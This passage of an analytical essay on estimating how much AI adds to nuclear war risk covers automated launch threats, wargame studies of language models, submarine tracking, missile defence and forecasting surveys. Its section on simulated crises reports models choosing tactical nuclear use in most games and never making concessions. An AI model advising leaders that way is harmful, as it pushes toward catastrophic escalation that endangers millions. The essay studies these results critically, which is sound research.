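Whether the restraint lasts depends partly on what a state could gain by abandoning it. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation could make nuclear threats more believable. A threat to attack a nuclear-armed opponent is normally hard to believe because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. A computer would carry out the threat despite that risk unless somebody programmed it to take the risk into account, so a leader who hands it the decision gives up the ability to back down.

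They tested this idea in three experiments. In September 2023, 800 British adults read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision, and others that an AI system would launch automatically. Those who read about the AI system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, and 20% of them strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9% of the other group.

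The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, dropped the statement that a computer would make the final decision. According to the earlier version of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025), participants again found the automated threat more believable. They also seemed more willing to back down, but that difference was no longer statistically significant.

In the third experiment, 117 members of the British parliament read both versions. They found the two threats about equally believable, putting the chance of nuclear use at 39.1% with automation and 38.5% without, but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or may have thought an automated threat would give them a better excuse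 for backing down.

The politicians' answers are probably the most relevant, and they are mixed. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, whereas a real government might well suspect a bluff. Still, even an uncertain advantage could tempt a leader who was losing a confrontation. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) warns that a state could use automation for conquest, not only to guarantee retaliation as the Soviet Union did. The researchers' experiments are a reason to put the chance of automation above zero, but an estimator can't determine from them whether it is 1% or 20%.

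### AI advice in simulated crises

AI can also influence a launch decision by advising the person who makes it. Pledges to keep humans in control of the decision don't rule this out, so the kind of advice AI systems give matters.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, and the 21 games lasted 329 turns. Each turn, both players chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They could announce one action and take another. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more violent one.

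| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a threat of strategic nuclear attack | Games with strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each percentage is the share of games in which the model went at least that far. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 never did, but it reached that level twice because simulated accidents escalated choices that were already extreme.

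Both sides sent nuclear signals, such as alerts and posturing, in 95% of the games. The AI Frontiers commentary describes this as models reaching for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time, which confuses signalling with using nuclear weapons.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a time limit and in every game with one. None of the models ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

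Jensen and colleagues used a simpler format to test more models. Two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate in a crisis. The researchers then varied which country was making the decision and added sentences that stressed the danger or mentioned a nuclear strike. They gave the resulting 9,514 prompts to eight models, five times each. The models chose from a fixed list of answers, which in the escalation scenarios ran from no escalation to nuclear use.

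Depending on the model, between 8% and 23% of the escalation answers were nuclear threats or nuclear use. Almost all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference a bias, because different states might have good reasons to behave differently.

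The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an officer who asked the same question twice could easily have received opposite advice.

### From simulations to real risk

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It used nuclear weapons in all of Payne's games with a deadline, but hardly ever in the benchmark. Payne's games were long contests that a player could win or lose, while the benchmark consisted of single questions with no consequences. Neither result can serve as the rate at which AI would recommend a nuclear attack, because that rate depends on the situation, and both studies used situations in which nuclear weapons were already relevant.

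The models' scores also can't be compared with human ones, because only models played Payne's games and Jensen and colleagues collected no answers from people. Jensen's team cites an earlier wargame about a US–China conflict in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but that game had no nuclear options. If human leaders would have made the same choices in Payne's games, the models' behaviour would not add to the risk.

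Turning such results into an estimate of excess risk requires several other probabilities. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a grave crisis between nuclear powers by 2045, a 10% chance that the leaders' choice in that crisis depends on AI advice, and that the advice raises the probability of nuclear war by five percentage points. The excess risk is 0.3 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.15 percentage points. If leaders were five times as likely to depend on AI advice, the excess risk would be 0.75 percentage points.

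The simulations help estimate only the last of these numbers, and only weakly, because the AI's advice might be good or bad. They don't measure how often crises occur. Sources also disagree about how much leaders would rely on AI. The AI Frontiers commentary predicts that political leaders will trust their own judgement, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative worries that AI could shorten the time for decisions so much that people have to rely on it.

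The simulations are more useful for deciding what to test. They show that a model can be restrained in one setting and aggressive in another, so a defence ministry can't assume a system is safe because it behaved well in an exercise without a deadline. Both studies also used models that are no longer the newest, and a military version with its own instructions and documents might behave differently.

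### What the baseline loses

Taking AI out of nuclear command would remove some protection as well as some danger. Besides reducing false alarms, AI in early warning might miss fewer real attacks, since it can process far more data in a few minutes than people can. Schwartz and Horowitz note that this advantage matters less to a state whose opponent has only a small arsenal, because there is less data to analyse.

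One difficulty is that nobody has data from a real nuclear war to train such a system on. Another is *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. In their original War on the Rocks article, Scharre and Depp use the Soviet false alarm of 1983 to show what human judgement can add. Petrov distrusted the warning because it showed suspiciously few missiles and early-warning radars hadn't picked them up. An officer used to a system that was nearly always right might not have checked.

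A warning system that produces fewer false alarms can still increase the danger if officers trust it more. Suppose that over 20 years an older system produces ten false alarms, and officers catch 99% of them. On average, 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 false alarms reach the country's leaders as real attacks. If an AI system produces only four false alarms over the same period, but officers catch only 95% because they trust it more, the average is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, twice as high. If the officers still caught 99%, the average would fall to 0.04.

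Scharre and Depp report that AI to protect command systems from hackers is already in development. This use is easier to justify because it has no role in deciding whether an attack is under way. A baseline without AI in nuclear command removes this protection but leaves attackers with all their AI tools. The baseline could then be more dangerous than the expected world, which would make AI's share of the risk negative. In a baseline with no military AI anywhere, hostile armed forces would lose their tools too. Criminals would keep theirs, and intelligence agencies might, depending on how the estimator defines "military".

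If AI for nuclear operations remains a low priority, its benefits and dangers in nuclear command will probably be modest for the next few years. An estimate for 2030 should then put AI's share of nuclear war risk close to zero. An estimate for 2045 would depend on whether states had rebuilt their warning systems around AI and whether their officers still questioned it.

### What passes around the boundary

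Even under a complete ban on military AI, soldiers and leaders would still live in a world full of civilian AI. An officer could use a private phone to ask a commercial chatbot to compare two plans, and the army's list of approved software wouldn't show it. The commentary in AI Frontiers notes that armed forces are also bringing civilian language models, trained largely on the open internet, into their own systems. A ban could stop that integration much more easily than private use.

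Armed forces could also buy the results of AI without running any themselves. A company might use AI to search satellite images of a missile base for unusual activity and sell its findings to any government. The estimator has to decide whether an army that reads the company's report is using AI. If it is, the baseline must also explain how the army is kept from seeing such findings when they appear in the news.

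False information can also come from outside the military. According to AI Frontiers, people have already used AI for political deception that misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and American and Pakistani leaders have both reacted to AI-generated images and spread them. A private citizen could make a fake video of a mobilisation that reaches a president through social media during a crisis.

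Civilian AI could also make a country richer and let it buy more conventional weapons. A rival might worry even if the country bought none. The AI Frontiers commentary suggests that leaders may not tolerate a gap in AI as they have tolerated gaps in weapons, because they believe that falling behind in AI would mean losing all influence over events. Germany tolerated a gap in warships before the First World War, when it kept competing with Britain despite launching only 17 large warships between 1908 and 1912 to Britain's 29. China has deterred the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700.

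Keeping AI out of the armed forces would reduce this fear only if everyone expected the restriction to hold. A government with a strong AI industry might be able to adapt civilian models for military use within weeks of a war starting. Its rivals would know this and might prepare for it or strike before the models were ready. The specification should therefore state whether armed forces still go without AI once fighting begins.

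These effects are present in both worlds, so they largely cancel out. In the opening example, the risk was 9% without military AI and 6% without advanced AI of any kind. Civilian AI would have to account for the three-percentage-point difference.

### When one side abstains alone

The baselines so far assume that all nuclear-armed states accept the same restriction. A single government can decide only for itself, and acting alone might have quite different effects. These made-up figures again assume an expected-world risk of 10%:

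| Restriction | Baseline risk if all states accept it | AI's share | Baseline risk if one state accepts it alone | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI launch authority | 9.9% | 1% | 9.95% | 0.5% |
| No AI in nuclear command | 9.5% | 5% | 9.8% | 2% |
| No military AI | 9% | 10% | 10.5% | −5% |

A state gives up very little by refusing AI launch authority, even if no other state does. A computer's mistake can't make its own forces launch, whatever its rivals do. The experiments on automated threats suggest one possible disadvantage, which is that a rival with an automatic system might be better at intimidating it. But automating its own launch decisions wouldn't make the state any safer from that rival, and would add a second machine that could fail.

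If only one state keeps AI out of its nuclear command, it avoids AI errors in its own warning and planning but remains exposed to those of its rivals. It also gives up any protection AI would have offered against hackers. The net effect on risk depends on which of these matters most.

Giving up all military AI unilaterally is the riskiest choice, because it could leave a state's conventional forces much weaker than its opponent's. States in that position sometimes rely more on nuclear weapons. As Jensen and colleagues point out, Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. A country that fell far behind in drones and targeting might adopt a similar policy. But its rival would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, and if the rival held back in response, the risk could fall towards the 9% in the table.

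That response is unlikely unless the rival believes the restriction is real. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not what software is running in its command posts. To prove that it had abstained, a government would have to let foreign inspectors examine some of its most secret systems, and the inspectors might learn how to attack them.

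## Comparing with a world where AI lacks particular capabilities

A ban on military AI would end thousands of uses at once, so AI's share against that baseline doesn't show which of them make nuclear war more likely. To find out, an estimator can suppose that no AI system has one particular capability, let the rest of AI develop as forecast, and estimate how the probability of nuclear war changes. If the risk is 10% in the expected world and 9.6% in a world where AI can't help find submarines, that capability accounts for 4% of the risk (these figures are made up too).

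Nobody has the AI capability in this baseline, so navies lose it, and so do the companies that analyse satellite images for them. The baseline removes only AI's contribution, so navies keep their sonar and human analysts, and may develop substitutes.

The capability needs a precise description. "Tracking submarines" is too vague, since navies have followed some submarines for decades. A better baseline might assume that AI can't enable anyone to track a patrolling missile submarine to within five kilometres for a week.

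Some capabilities are easier to remove than others. The sea may hide submarines too well for any amount of computing to find them, even if AI is superb at everything else. Cyberattack is harder to remove on its own, because finding a flaw in software is much of the work of repairing it. An AI that couldn't attack command systems would probably be worse at defending them too, so the estimator has to decide whether to remove both abilities.

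### Tracking submarines and mobile launchers

A capability leads to war only if several things happen in turn. For submarine tracking, the steps and their made-up probabilities might be:

| Step | Probability, given the steps above it |
|---|---|
| Before 2045, AI lets one state follow most of a rival's missile submarines | 30% |
| The rival doesn't quickly restore its second-strike capability | 40% |
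| A grave crisis begins while the rival is exposed | 30% |
| The exposure turns the crisis into a nuclear war that wouldn't otherwise have happened | 10% |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives an excess risk of 0.36 percentage points, or 3.6% of a total risk of 10%. The last step is the least likely to follow from the ones before it, and its estimate needs the most care because raising it from 10% to 20% doubles the result, while raising the top row from 30% to 40% adds only a third.

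*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes how the tracking might work. A moving submarine can leave a wake on the surface that radar satellites detect in some conditions. Satellites with lasers might detect even a stationary submarine at depths of up to about 200 metres if the sky is clear. Neither method can keep a submarine in view for long, so underwater drones would have to follow it, and AI would help them operate without a human pilot. The same radar satellites could look for the trucks that carry some Chinese and Russian missiles.

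Even with all this, a leader who could track nine submarines out of ten would have to worry about the tenth, so the decision to attack is the weakest step here. The danger comes mainly from a crisis in which the exposed state fears losing its submarines or its opponent is tempted to destroy them.

### Missile defence

For missile defence to cause a war, AI has to make interceptors much better or cheaper, a state has to deploy enough of them, and its opponent has to find no way around them. Then either the state has to take a risk it would otherwise have avoided in a crisis, or the opponent has to attack before the defences are complete.

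The weakest step is probably the opponent's failure to get past the defences. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND volume, James Fearon lists many ways a state could respond to better defences. It could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or surround its warheads with decoys. It could also use weapons other than missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defence. A desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its opponent's cities, as smugglers already do with drugs.

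These countermeasures have risks of their own. A hidden bomb in a foreign port would be hard to guard and might cause a war if anyone found it. A baseline without AI missile defence therefore also leaves out the dangerous things states would do to defeat such defences.

### Cyberattack on command systems

To disarm an opponent through its computers, an attacker would need AI to find a flaw, and would also need a way to reach networks that aren't connected to the internet and a disruption that lasted long enough to matter. Fearon thinks states can make this very difficult by isolating their systems more thoroughly and by combining encryption with printed tables of random codes. The weakest step is the one from disabled networks to destroyed weapons. Fearon points out that disabling communications is temporary, so the opponent can still retaliate later unless the attacker destroys the weapons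 or overthrows the government in the meantime.

A cyberattack could also lead to war in fewer steps, even if it fails. If officers discover an intruder in their command system during a crisis, they may conclude that a nuclear attack is about to begin and urge their leaders to launch first. The most doubtful step is that the leaders would agree to launch when no missiles are in the air.

Cyberattacks could also make war slightly less likely. Fearon suggests that if both sides suspect hidden flaws in their own systems, neither will be confident that a complicated attack would work. The baseline would lack this effect too.

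The 2024 nuclear survey offers a little evidence on the size of these effects. Williams and colleagues asked what participants would forecast if, by 2030, two or more nuclear states agreed not to launch cyberattacks on one another's nuclear command systems. The median expert would lower their probability of a nuclear catastrophe (more than 10 million deaths) by about a tenth, and the median superforecaster wouldn't change theirs. But an agreement wouldn't remove the capability, and states that reached one would probably be on better terms anyway.

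### Automated weapons research

AI that designs weapons works indirectly, by making everything else on the list cheaper and quicker to build. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics. The estimate is based on the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21% to 22%. Most of this spending is on office work that AI might do. The remaining 31% to 51% goes on producing what they sell, including materials, components and physical labour.

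This alone supports a large saving, but not a tenfold one. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production. Pimpale gives the example of star trackers, instruments that measure which way a satellite is facing. They can cost over $100,000, although the parts may be worth only a few thousand, because the cost of design and testing is spread over a small number of sales. Pimpale expects even larger savings on military products, since they require more paperwork and staff with security clearances.

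The size of the saving matters because it affects the *cost-exchange ratio*, the amount one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other side spends. In Pimpale's illustration, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side building missiles wins the competition easily. The side building interceptors would win if they cost $100,000, but that would take a hundredfold fall in cost. A tenfold fall would only make the two equally expensive, though a rich attacker might accept equal costs if it expected to destroy most of the other side's missiles on the ground.

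The weakest step is turning a design into a working force. As Fearon argues, somebody has to build the factories, train the crews and settle thousands of small disputes between people who want different things. AI can't settle those disputes by calculation alone, so a state with brilliant designs might take years to deploy them, and its rivals would have time to respond.

Weapons research could also lead to nuclear use without threatening anyone's second strike. Fearon worries more about AI helping small groups make biological and chemical weapons, but thinks it might also begin to make nuclear or radiological weapons easier to obtain. In the 2024 survey, the median expert would have doubled their forecast of nuclear catastrophe if they learned that a non-state group had acquired a nuclear weapon, but gave such an acquisition only a 1% chance by 2030.

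### Could AI make a disarming strike possible?

Three of these capabilities, and the weapons research behind them, matter mainly because they might let a state destroy its opponent's nuclear forces without suffering retaliation. Pimpale lists six requirements for such an attack. The attacker has to:

- prevent the opponent from launching as soon as it detects the attack
- find and destroy its submarines
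- find and destroy its mobile launchers
- destroy its missile silos
- intercept any missiles that survive
- overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

Pimpale argues that these requirements have protected deterrence because meeting them all was too expensive, not because it was physically impossible. A state with a large lead in AI could pursue them together at low cost, while its rival still paid the old prices for every new silo and submarine. Pimpale also thinks the reluctance might weaken, because more accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads. That might reduce expected deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands.

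Fearon replies that such an attack would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, and that nobody could rehearse it. If an attacker is 90% sure of meeting each of the five military requirements, and the chances are independent, the probability of meeting all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of retaliation. In practice AI might improve all five together, but everything would still have to work on the same day.

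The opponent can also make the attacker's task harder without matching its technology. It can add decoys, move its launchers at random, or keep missile submarines in large lakes such as Baikal or Superior, where enemy ships can't follow. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining so much uncertain sensor data may be beyond any computer. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* summarises an interview with two security researchers who hold a similar view. They think AI could help track submarines and recognise mobile launchers, but expect physics and countermeasures to limit the gains.

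Fearon has the better argument about a reliable disarming strike on a large, well-hidden arsenal. Many of his countermeasures are cheap, which weakens the claim that the side behind in AI couldn't afford them. Pimpale's case is stronger for a state with few weapons, or for the years before countermeasures are ready. In late 2025, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 30% chance of "yes" to the question *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (will_aldred, 2024), though only 34 people had taken part.

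### When the fear outlasts the capability

Fearon considers a planned disarming strike unlikely, but accepts that AI could still harm nuclear stability. States may take dangerous steps as they race to protect their forces, he grants, and each side's fear of being struck first could turn an intense crisis into a war.

According to the volume's introduction, two other contributors discuss how beliefs affect stability: Karl Mueller emphasises that it depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right, and Miles Brundage warns that a state which thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear forces may feel it has to attack first. Pimpale expects that even before anyone finishes building the weapons, fear will lead governments to enlarge their arsenals and prepare to launch on warning of an attack.

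Fear doesn't necessarily lead to an attack, though. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that intelligence about a rival's AI is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war. American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters, but an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that nothing similar is likely to show that a rival has built a superintelligent system. This uncertainty removes an obvious moment to attack, but it also makes it hard to reassure a government that is already worried.

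The distinction affects AI's share of the risk. Suppose that in the expected world, with a risk of 10%, the ability to track submarines adds 0.5 percentage points and the fear of it adds another 1.5:

| What the baseline removes | Baseline risk | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The capability, while the fear remains | 9.5% | 5% |
| The capability and the fear | 8% | 20% |

If Fearon is right that countermeasures would work, the figure in the top row could be close to zero while the figure below it stayed large. The estimator therefore has to specify what leaders in the baseline believe. If a physical limit keeps submarines safe from AI, most of the leaders' worry should fade once scientists have publicly demonstrated that limit, but not before.

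Neither row fits a policy of preparing countermeasures. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), for example, propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States get better at countering rivals' military AI instead of trying to slow AI progress. The baseline for that policy would keep the tracking capability and improve the defences against it, which might reduce both the danger and the fear.

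### What forecasters said about submarines

The 2024 survey's result on submarine detection seems to support the sceptics. Williams and colleagues found that learning missile submarines had become more detectable wouldn't change the median participant's forecast of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. By comparison, the median expert would roughly triple the forecast after learning that at least 500 people had died in a conflict between Russia and the United States.

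The question was whether, on 1 January 2030, most members of an expert panel would agree that better detection or tracking had made at least one of the Chinese, Russian and US missile submarine fleets "significantly less reliable for second strike assurance" than on 1 January 2024. The researchers explained that a fall in military experts' confidence to 75% of its earlier level would count, but a fall to 95% wouldn't.

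The result is less reassuring when the two groups are separated. The median superforecaster still made no change, but the median expert multiplied the forecast by 1.1, and at least a quarter of the experts multiplied it by two or more.

We can turn these factors into rough shares. The median expert saw a 25% chance that submarines would become less reliable in this sense. Suppose a forecaster agrees, puts the total risk at 5%, and would raise it to 5.5% if the change happened. The forecasts with and without the change, weighted by probability, must average 5%, so the risk without it is (5 − 0.25 × 5.5) ÷ 0.75 = 4.83%. The share is 1 − (4.83 ÷ 5), or about 3%. A forecaster who would instead double the risk to 10% must put it at 3.33% without the change, which makes the share 33%.

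Even these shares don't measure AI's effect directly, for several reasons:

- The question covered any improvement in detection, with or without AI.
- An advance that navies had already countered didn't count, and neither did a belief that submarines would become vulnerable after 2030. The answers therefore leave out much of the fear that worries Mueller and Brundage.
- The answers are conditional forecasts, like those in LEAP, so they may also reflect what less reliable submarines would reveal about relations between the powers.
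- The experts spread the risk of catastrophe across several regions, including South Asia and Korea, where American, Russian and Chinese submarines may matter less.

The survey is decent evidence that most specialists in 2024 didn't regard submarine detection before 2030 as a leading cause of nuclear catastrophe, but it is much weaker evidence about AI in the 2040s.

### Asking better questions

Research on biological risk offers a good model for asking about a single capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics. The median expert put the chance of one that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%. The forecast rose to 1.5% assuming AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting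 laboratory experiments.

The researchers described 13 possible AI capabilities in this way, many of them as results on specific tests, so they could check whether AI had already reached one of the thresholds. Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do so in April 2025.

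The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With the same AI capability, the estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

The researchers' "baseline" of 0.3% is a forecast for the expected world, which already allows for some chance that AI will pass the test. Calculating the capability's share as 1 − (0.3 ÷ 1.5), or 80%, would wrongly treat that baseline as the risk without the capability. If the chance of passing were 10%, the risk without the capability would be (0.3 − 0.1 × 1.5) ÷ 0.9 = 0.17%, and the capability would account for about 44% of the 0.3%. A nuclear survey should avoid this problem by asking directly for the risk without the capability.

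In a later study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the institute showed forecasters the results of a trial that measured how much AI helped people with laboratory work. Most slightly lowered their forecasts of a large outbreak, and the forecasters' views moved closer together. They thought an outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement. Presumably the risk rises less than the skill because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill to cause an epidemic.

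A similar nuclear survey might ask forecasters to consider an AI system tracking a missile submarine to within five kilometres for a week, in a naval exercise before 2031. They would estimate the risk of nuclear war if this happens, if it doesn't, and if it happens but navies then deploy effective decoys. The main difficulty is secrecy, because a navy that learned to track submarines would probably tell nobody, whereas biologists can publish their tests.

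### Why the shares don't add up

Shares for separate capabilities can overlap, just as shares for separate risk factors can, so adding them up works only if each capability contributes to the risk independently. Suppose that 2 points of a 10% risk come from wars that AI makes possible through submarine tracking and missile defence. Attackers might need both capabilities, or either might be enough:

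| What the baseline removes | If war needs both | If either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking only | 8% risk, 20% share | 10% risk, 0% share |
| Missile defence only | 8% risk, 20% share | 10% risk, 0% share |
| Both | 8% risk, 20% share | 8% risk, 20% share |

If the attacker needs both capabilities, the two separate shares include the same wars and add up to 40%, twice the true figure. If either capability is enough, removing one changes nothing because the other can still cause the same wars. The separate shares then add up to zero, which wrongly suggests that neither capability adds to the risk.

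Pimpale's six requirements are an extreme example of the first case. If a war that accounts for 20% of the risk could happen only when an attacker met all six, each requirement would have a share of 20%, and the six would add up to 120%. But tracking and missile defence are partly substitutes because, as Pimpale notes, an attacker with better missile defence can tolerate missing a few more missiles on the ground. The real figures therefore probably fall between the two columns.

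Using AI to research weapons causes another kind of double counting. If that research produces the sensors and interceptors, removing it also removes much of the improvement in tracking and missile defence, so the share of risk attributed to the research includes some of the risk also attributed to those two capabilities.

An estimator who needs shares that add up can remove the capabilities one after another and credit each with the further reduction its removal brings. When war needs both capabilities, the first one removed gets 20% and the other gets nothing. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each 10%. But the average is also 10% each when either capability alone is enough for war, so it doesn't show whether removing just one would prevent all of these wars or none of them.

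It is better to report separate and combined removals side by side. Four capabilities make 16 combinations, counting the expected world where none is removed, and that is too many for most surveys. Forecasters could start with the pairs most likely to interact, such as tracking and missile defence, and treat the capabilities in other pairs as independent unless somebody can describe a war that depends on both.

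## Estimating the risk of nuclear war in a world that will not exist

Most of the baseline risks so far are made up. Replacing them requires asking forecasters how likely nuclear war would be in a world that nobody will observe. A forecaster can correctly answer the obvious question, "How likely is nuclear war by 2045 if AI progress is slow?", and still give a number that is no use as a baseline.

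### What slow progress would reveal

A forecaster who learns that AI progress was slow will wonder why. One possible reason is a war over Taiwan that stopped chip production, and a world that has had such a conflict is much more likely to have had a nuclear war.

Suppose the risk of nuclear war is 10% in the expected world (these figures are made up too). If AI progress turns out to be slow, there is an 80% chance that the cause was benign, such as a technical limit, and a 20% chance that it was a war. The risk of nuclear war is 4% if the cause was benign and 30% if it was a war. The risk given slow progress is then 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 30% = 9.2%, and AI's share is 1 − (9.2 ÷ 10) = 8%. If an agreement slows progress instead, the risk is 4% and AI's share is 60%.

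The 9.2% is a conditional forecast, the probability of nuclear war once we learn that AI progress was slow, taking into account whatever else that tells us about the world. The 4% is an intervention forecast, the probability if somebody slows progress in a stated way and the rest of the world starts as it is. A historian in 2045 who knows only that AI progress was slow should use the 9.2%, but a government considering the agreement needs the 4%.

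Judea Pearl is well known for this distinction between observing and intervening. A falling barometer is a good reason to expect rain, but pushing the needle down won't make it rain. Someone who sees the needle fall can reason backwards to the drop in air pressure that moved it, then forwards to the weather. Pushing the needle breaks its link with the air pressure, so only the effects of the push matter. Pearl writes the two probabilities as P(rain | low needle) and P(rain | do(low needle)). In the AI example, reasoning backwards from slow progress leads to the war over Taiwan as a possible cause.

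The 4% is slightly too low, because a war over Taiwan could still break out after the agreement. Suppose forecasters now give such a war a 5% chance, expect it to slow AI whenever it happens, and give slow progress from any cause a 25% chance. War then occurs in a fifth of the slow worlds, as in the example, so learning that progress was slow raises the chance of war from 5% to 20%. An agreement that has no effect on Taiwan leaves that chance at 5%. The risk under the agreement is therefore 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 30% = 5.3%, and AI's share is 47%.

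A conditional forecast can also overstate AI's share. If slow AI progress would usually result from better relations between the US and China, the risk given slow progress would be low partly because of those relations. An estimator who used that forecast as the baseline would attribute the reduction in risk from better relations to slower AI.

### How the 2024 nuclear survey asked

Williams and colleagues used both kinds of question. In their first round, from March to May 2024, participants considered events that might happen by 2030, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. They estimated how likely each event was, and how likely a nuclear catastrophe would be if it happened and if it didn't. The researchers warn that the answers don't measure causal effects. A participant might lower the forecast after learning of an arms control agreement because the agreement was a sign of better relations,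 even without thinking it would achieve anything itself.

The second round, from June to August, was about policies. This time the researchers told participants to consider only what a policy would cause, and to ignore what they could infer about the world from its adoption. Under one policy, China, France, Russia, the UK and the US would develop a common way of assessing the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, and suspend the uses they judged too dangerous.

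The median expert thought this policy would reduce the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster by 7%. These may be the closest thing to published estimates of AI's share of nuclear war risk. If the policy is the baseline, the median expert's estimate implies that the dangerous uses of AI account for 20% of the risk. But the policy also included talks on AI-enabled cyberattacks, so some of the reduction may come from those talks. Participants may also have found it hard to ignore what such an agreement would reveal about relations between the five states.

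None of the published answers had the AI policy raising the risk. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers treated such an answer as a mistake unless the participant's written reasons showed that it was intentional. They didn't apply this test to answers in the other direction. The rule is a reasonable way to catch typing errors, but a survey about AI's share should ask for reasons in both cases, since whether AI raises or lowers the risk is part of the question.

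Some answers also contradicted one another. The overall risk is a weighted average of the risks with and without an event, so it can't be 5% if the risk is 4% when China invades Taiwan and 3% when it doesn't. The researchers corrected obvious slips, such as a missing decimal point, and deleted what they couldn't correct. They deleted all of a person's answers to a group of questions if that person made three or more errors in the group. For the questions about events, this excluded 19 of the 110 experts and two of the 41 superforecasters.

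The test caught only the cases where both conditional forecasts were above the overall forecast or both were below it. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and puts the risk of nuclear war at 20% if the event happens, 4.9% if it doesn't, and 5% overall. These answers pass the test, but the two conditional forecasts imply an overall risk of 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 4.9%, or about 6.4%. It would be better to show forecasters the overall risk that their answers imply and let them decide which number to change.

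### What Metaculus leaves out

will_aldred's question about nuclear deterrence belongs to a Metaculus series about the world five years after AGI arrives. Another question in the series, *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?*, had a forecast of 10% when 36 people had taken part, and 8% in late 2025.

Even if a world war were the same thing as a nuclear war, we would still need to compare the 8% with the chance of a world war over the same years without AGI, and the series doesn't seem to include a question about that. Such a question would also be hard to write, because the years it should cover depend on when AGI arrives. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2028 is thinking about 2033, while one who expects it in 2040 is thinking about 2045.

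The 8% isn't quite the risk from AGI's first five years either. As worded, the question seems to include a world war that breaks out before AGI arrives. The forecast is also conditional on AGI being built, and if it is built, a war probably hasn't destroyed the chip industry first.

### Asking for an intervention forecast

A survey could ask for both sides of the comparison directly. It would go roughly like this:

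1. Define the event, the dates and the baseline, using the specification list from earlier.
2. State what brings the baseline about, and tell forecasters not to treat it as a clue to anything else.
3. Ask each forecaster for the risk in both worlds, with written reasons. Half of them should start with the baseline and half with the expected world, in case the order affects the answers.
4. Ask for the ordinary conditional forecast as well, and for the likeliest reasons why progress might be slow.
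5. Return contradictory answers to the forecaster for correction.
6. Calculate each forecaster's own share.

For a baseline in which AI stops improving, the question might read:

> Suppose that after 31 December 2026 nobody can build an AI system that scores higher on [a named set of tests] than the best system that exists on that day, because the known methods have reached a technical limit. Everything else starts as it really is on that day, and governments, companies and armed forces then respond as you think they would. Do not treat the limit as evidence of a war, an agreement or anything else. What is the probability that, before the end of 2045, nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period? What is the probability of the same event in the world you actually expect?

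To ask about a treaty, the survey would replace the technical limit with the treaty's terms. Forecasters should then include the treaty's effect on relations between the powers, but they should not infer from its signing how good those relations already were. Some forecasters will miss this distinction because it is subtle.

The written reasons and the extra questions help to show when the method has failed:

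| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| The forecaster treats the baseline as a clue | The reasons discuss what must have gone wrong, or the intervention forecast equals the conditional one although the forecaster named war as a likely cause |
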